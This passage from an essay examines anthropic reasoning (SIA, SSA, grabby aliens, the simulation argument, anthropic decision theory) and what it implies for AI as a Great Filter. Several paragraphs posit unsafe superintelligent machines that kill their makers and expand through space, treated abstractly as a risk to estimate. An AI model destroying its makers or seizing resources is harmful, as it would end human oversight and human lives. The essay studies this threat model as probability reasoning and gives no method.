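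Their discussion doesn't mention AI or machine successors, which is a serious gap because survival is not a necessary challenge if a machine can kill its makers and then expand. They define q as the fraction of civilisations that result in cosmic expansion, which would naturally include expansion by such a machine. If half of all expansions are by unsafe machines, whether q is 0.5 or 0.01, the chance that our own machines destroy us and expand falls from about 13 per cent to 1 per cent under SIA, and so does the chance that we expand safely. SIA increases only the risks that leave nothing behind to expand.

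Even a silent AI disaster is only one possible reason for a low q, along with other disasters and a general lack of interest in expanding. Dividing by q most affects our estimates for the hazards we understand least. If we knew that 90 per cent of civilisations survived nuclear weapons, SIA would not change that figure. But if the chance of avoiding a silent AI disaster could be either 50 per cent or 1 per cent, SIA would strongly favour 1 per cent. The same would be true of any other hazard we understood as poorly.

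The result also depends on life possibly being common. If chemists showed that civilisations arise too rarely to fill the universe even when half of them expand, new ones would have plenty of room to arise whatever q was, and SIA would no longer favour a low q.

### Grabby aliens

The model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the time at which we exist and does not explicitly rely on SIA. Hanson and colleagues call a civilisation grabby if it expands at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls and stops only when it meets another grabby civilisation. An unsafe superintelligence that spread after destroying its makers would meet this definition.

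The model is meant to explain why we exist so early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last around two thousand times as long. If a civilisation requires several hard steps, its chance of appearing rises steeply with time, so most civilisations should appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. With six hard steps, we would be among roughly the earliest 11 per cent even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years. If planets around small stars can stay habitable for trillions of years, we would be among the earliest 1 per cent.

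Grabby civilisations would explain why we live so early in the universe's history. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can appear in empty space, so anyone who sees an empty sky must live before then.

The model has three unknowns, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we can observe:

- **How steeply the chance of a civilisation rises with time.** Events in Earth's history suggest between three and twelve hard steps, with six as a cautious middle estimate.
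- **How often grabby civilisations appear.** Hanson and colleagues assume that the present date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin.
- **How fast they expand.** Their territories would usually look much larger than the full Moon, and we see none, so they probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

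The model also links our prospects to the number of quiet civilisations. Suppose one quiet civilisation in R becomes grabby. At the middle estimate, R must exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in the Milky Way. For us to expect one to be active there now, R must exceed ten million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years each. The expected number rises in proportion to R, so the 100 million past civilisations implied by Garrett's figures would require an R of about a trillion. For the filter claim to hold, AI would then have to leave only about one civilisation in a trillion able to expand, even through its machines.

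Hanson and colleagues add that SIA would favour high values of R, in line with Olson and Ord's result. Without SIA, the model doesn't require a high R. If half of all civilisations became grabby, we would have no quiet neighbours, and our own prospects could be good.

One weakness of the model is that it changes its reference class. The number of hard steps comes partly from comparing us with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, roughly five billion years. But we seem especially early only when compared with observers on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years. In that comparison, the fact that we orbit a Sun-like star suggests that long-lived planets are unsuitable or that there are few hard steps, and either would remove the puzzle of why we are so early. There may be other reasons to believe in several hard steps, such as the complexity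 of the simplest known cells, but Mills and colleagues have shown how uncertain those reasons are.

### We might be simulated

An advanced civilisation could have enough computing power to simulate enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours. In his simulation argument, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true: civilisations like ours very probably die out before they can do this, those that can do it hardly ever choose to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

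Xu, whose essay is based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that SIA strongly favours the last possibility. SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers in our apparent situation, and simulations could contain far more of them than natural planets. If expanding civilisations created a trillion times as many such observers per galaxy as there would be in a universe full of short-lived natural civilisations, SIA would favour expansion with simulations over Grace's late filter by a trillion to one.

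In this case, SIA favours worlds where civilisations expand often enough to use nearly all the universe's resources. It doesn't matter much whether one civilisation in ten expands or one in a million, as long as they fill the available space. So SIA no longer gives a strong reason to expect a late filter in the unsimulated universe. It also no longer counts against unsafe superintelligences that expand, since they might run simulations too, for instance to predict how rivals they could meet would behave.

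If we are in a simulation, our civilisation will probably end before it spreads to the stars, because simulating one planet takes far less computation than simulating a civilisation that spans many galaxies. But that would not be evidence about whether superintelligence can be made safe.

If we assume we are not in a simulation, we can exclude simulated observers from the calculation, and Grace's argument regains its full strength. People might reasonably assume this when planning for the long-term future, because their choices would have much larger consequences if they were not simulated. But someone who relies on SIA to conclude that doom is likely has to explain why they disregard its even stronger conclusion that we are simulated.

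### Is SIA a good rule?

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. In the story, physicists have narrowed the theories of everything down to two, which fit the evidence equally well. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other a universe with a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher says the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

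Most people find this absurd, but it follows directly from SIA. Grace's argument has the same form, since it draws a conclusion, without using any chemistry, about how often life begins. The story does not show that SSA is better, because SSA also has consequences that seem strange, such as learning from your birth rank alone that humanity will probably end soon.

Grace's third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, avoids treating anyone as a random sample. It asks how likely a world is to contain at least one person with exactly your experiences. If each of N observers has a tiny chance ε of having them, that probability is about

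1 − e<sup>−Nε</sup>

When Nε is small, doubling the number of observers nearly doubles the probability, so the rule gives much the same results as SIA. When Nε is large, the probability is already close to 1, so adding observers makes almost no difference. Xu notes that the reasoning therefore undermines itself. It favours large worlds only if you probably have no duplicates, but it leads you to believe in a world so large that you almost certainly have many.

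Infinite universes create a similar problem for SIA. A commenter on *SIA won't doom you* pointed out that an infinite universe contains infinitely many civilisations at our stage whether they are common or rare, so counting them can't favour either possibility. Olson and Ord instead count observers per unit of volume, which restores the argument but needs its own justification.

They also propose a way to test SIA. If spacecraft could travel between galaxies at nearly the speed of light, that would count against the low speeds SIA leads us to expect, and so against the pessimism about our survival that comes from the same reasoning. They mention Breakthrough Starshot, a project aiming for a fifth of the speed of light, as an early indication. But the test works only to the extent that telescopes would miss expanding civilisations. If we would have seen nearly all of them, as Hanson and colleagues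 suppose, the empty sky has already cancelled most of SIA's prediction of low speeds. Fast spacecraft would then be unsurprising and would not test the low estimate of q.

### Decisions without a rule

Several commenters on *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* suggested that the right probability depends on what you use it for. In the rooms example, suppose everyone has to guess how the coin landed before seeing their number. If each person who is right wins a pound, "tails" is a much better guess, because it wins the group an average of £500 per toss, against £5 for "heads". If the whole group shares one prize for a correct guess, the two guesses are equally good. People should therefore bet as SIA recommends when each correct guess wins its own prize, and as SSA recommends when the group shares one.

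Xu prefers Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an approach of this kind, to SIA. Under it, you ask what would happen if everyone in your situation made the same choice, rather than which world you are probably in.

A later extension of the grabby aliens model compares this approach with SIA and SSA. It starts from estimates similar to those of Sandberg and colleagues, with three different assumptions about how hard it is for civilisations to arise. It then takes account of when we appeared and of our seeing no grabby civilisations:

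| Approach | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe, or the weight to give this in decisions |
|---|---|
| SIA | less than 0.1% |
| SSA, comparing us with observers in civilisations that have not become grabby | 68–95% |
| Decisions that aim at the greatest total welfare | 0.2% |
| Decisions that aim at the highest average welfare | 70–94% |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the disagreement comes from the rules and values. The high figures for SSA and average welfare also depend on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If astronomers found that these planets could, a universe with many expanding civilisations would become more likely under those approaches too.

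The decision approach also changes what a low q means for decisions. Suppose again that q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01, and that the vast future of the civilisations that succeed matters most. There are 50 times as many civilisations like ours if q is 0.01, but each is only a fiftieth as likely to expand. The expected number that expand is therefore the same for both values of q, so both deserve equal weight in a decision. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would still give 98 per cent of the weight to the lower value, because those people are equally at risk in every civilisation, whether or not it would have expanded.
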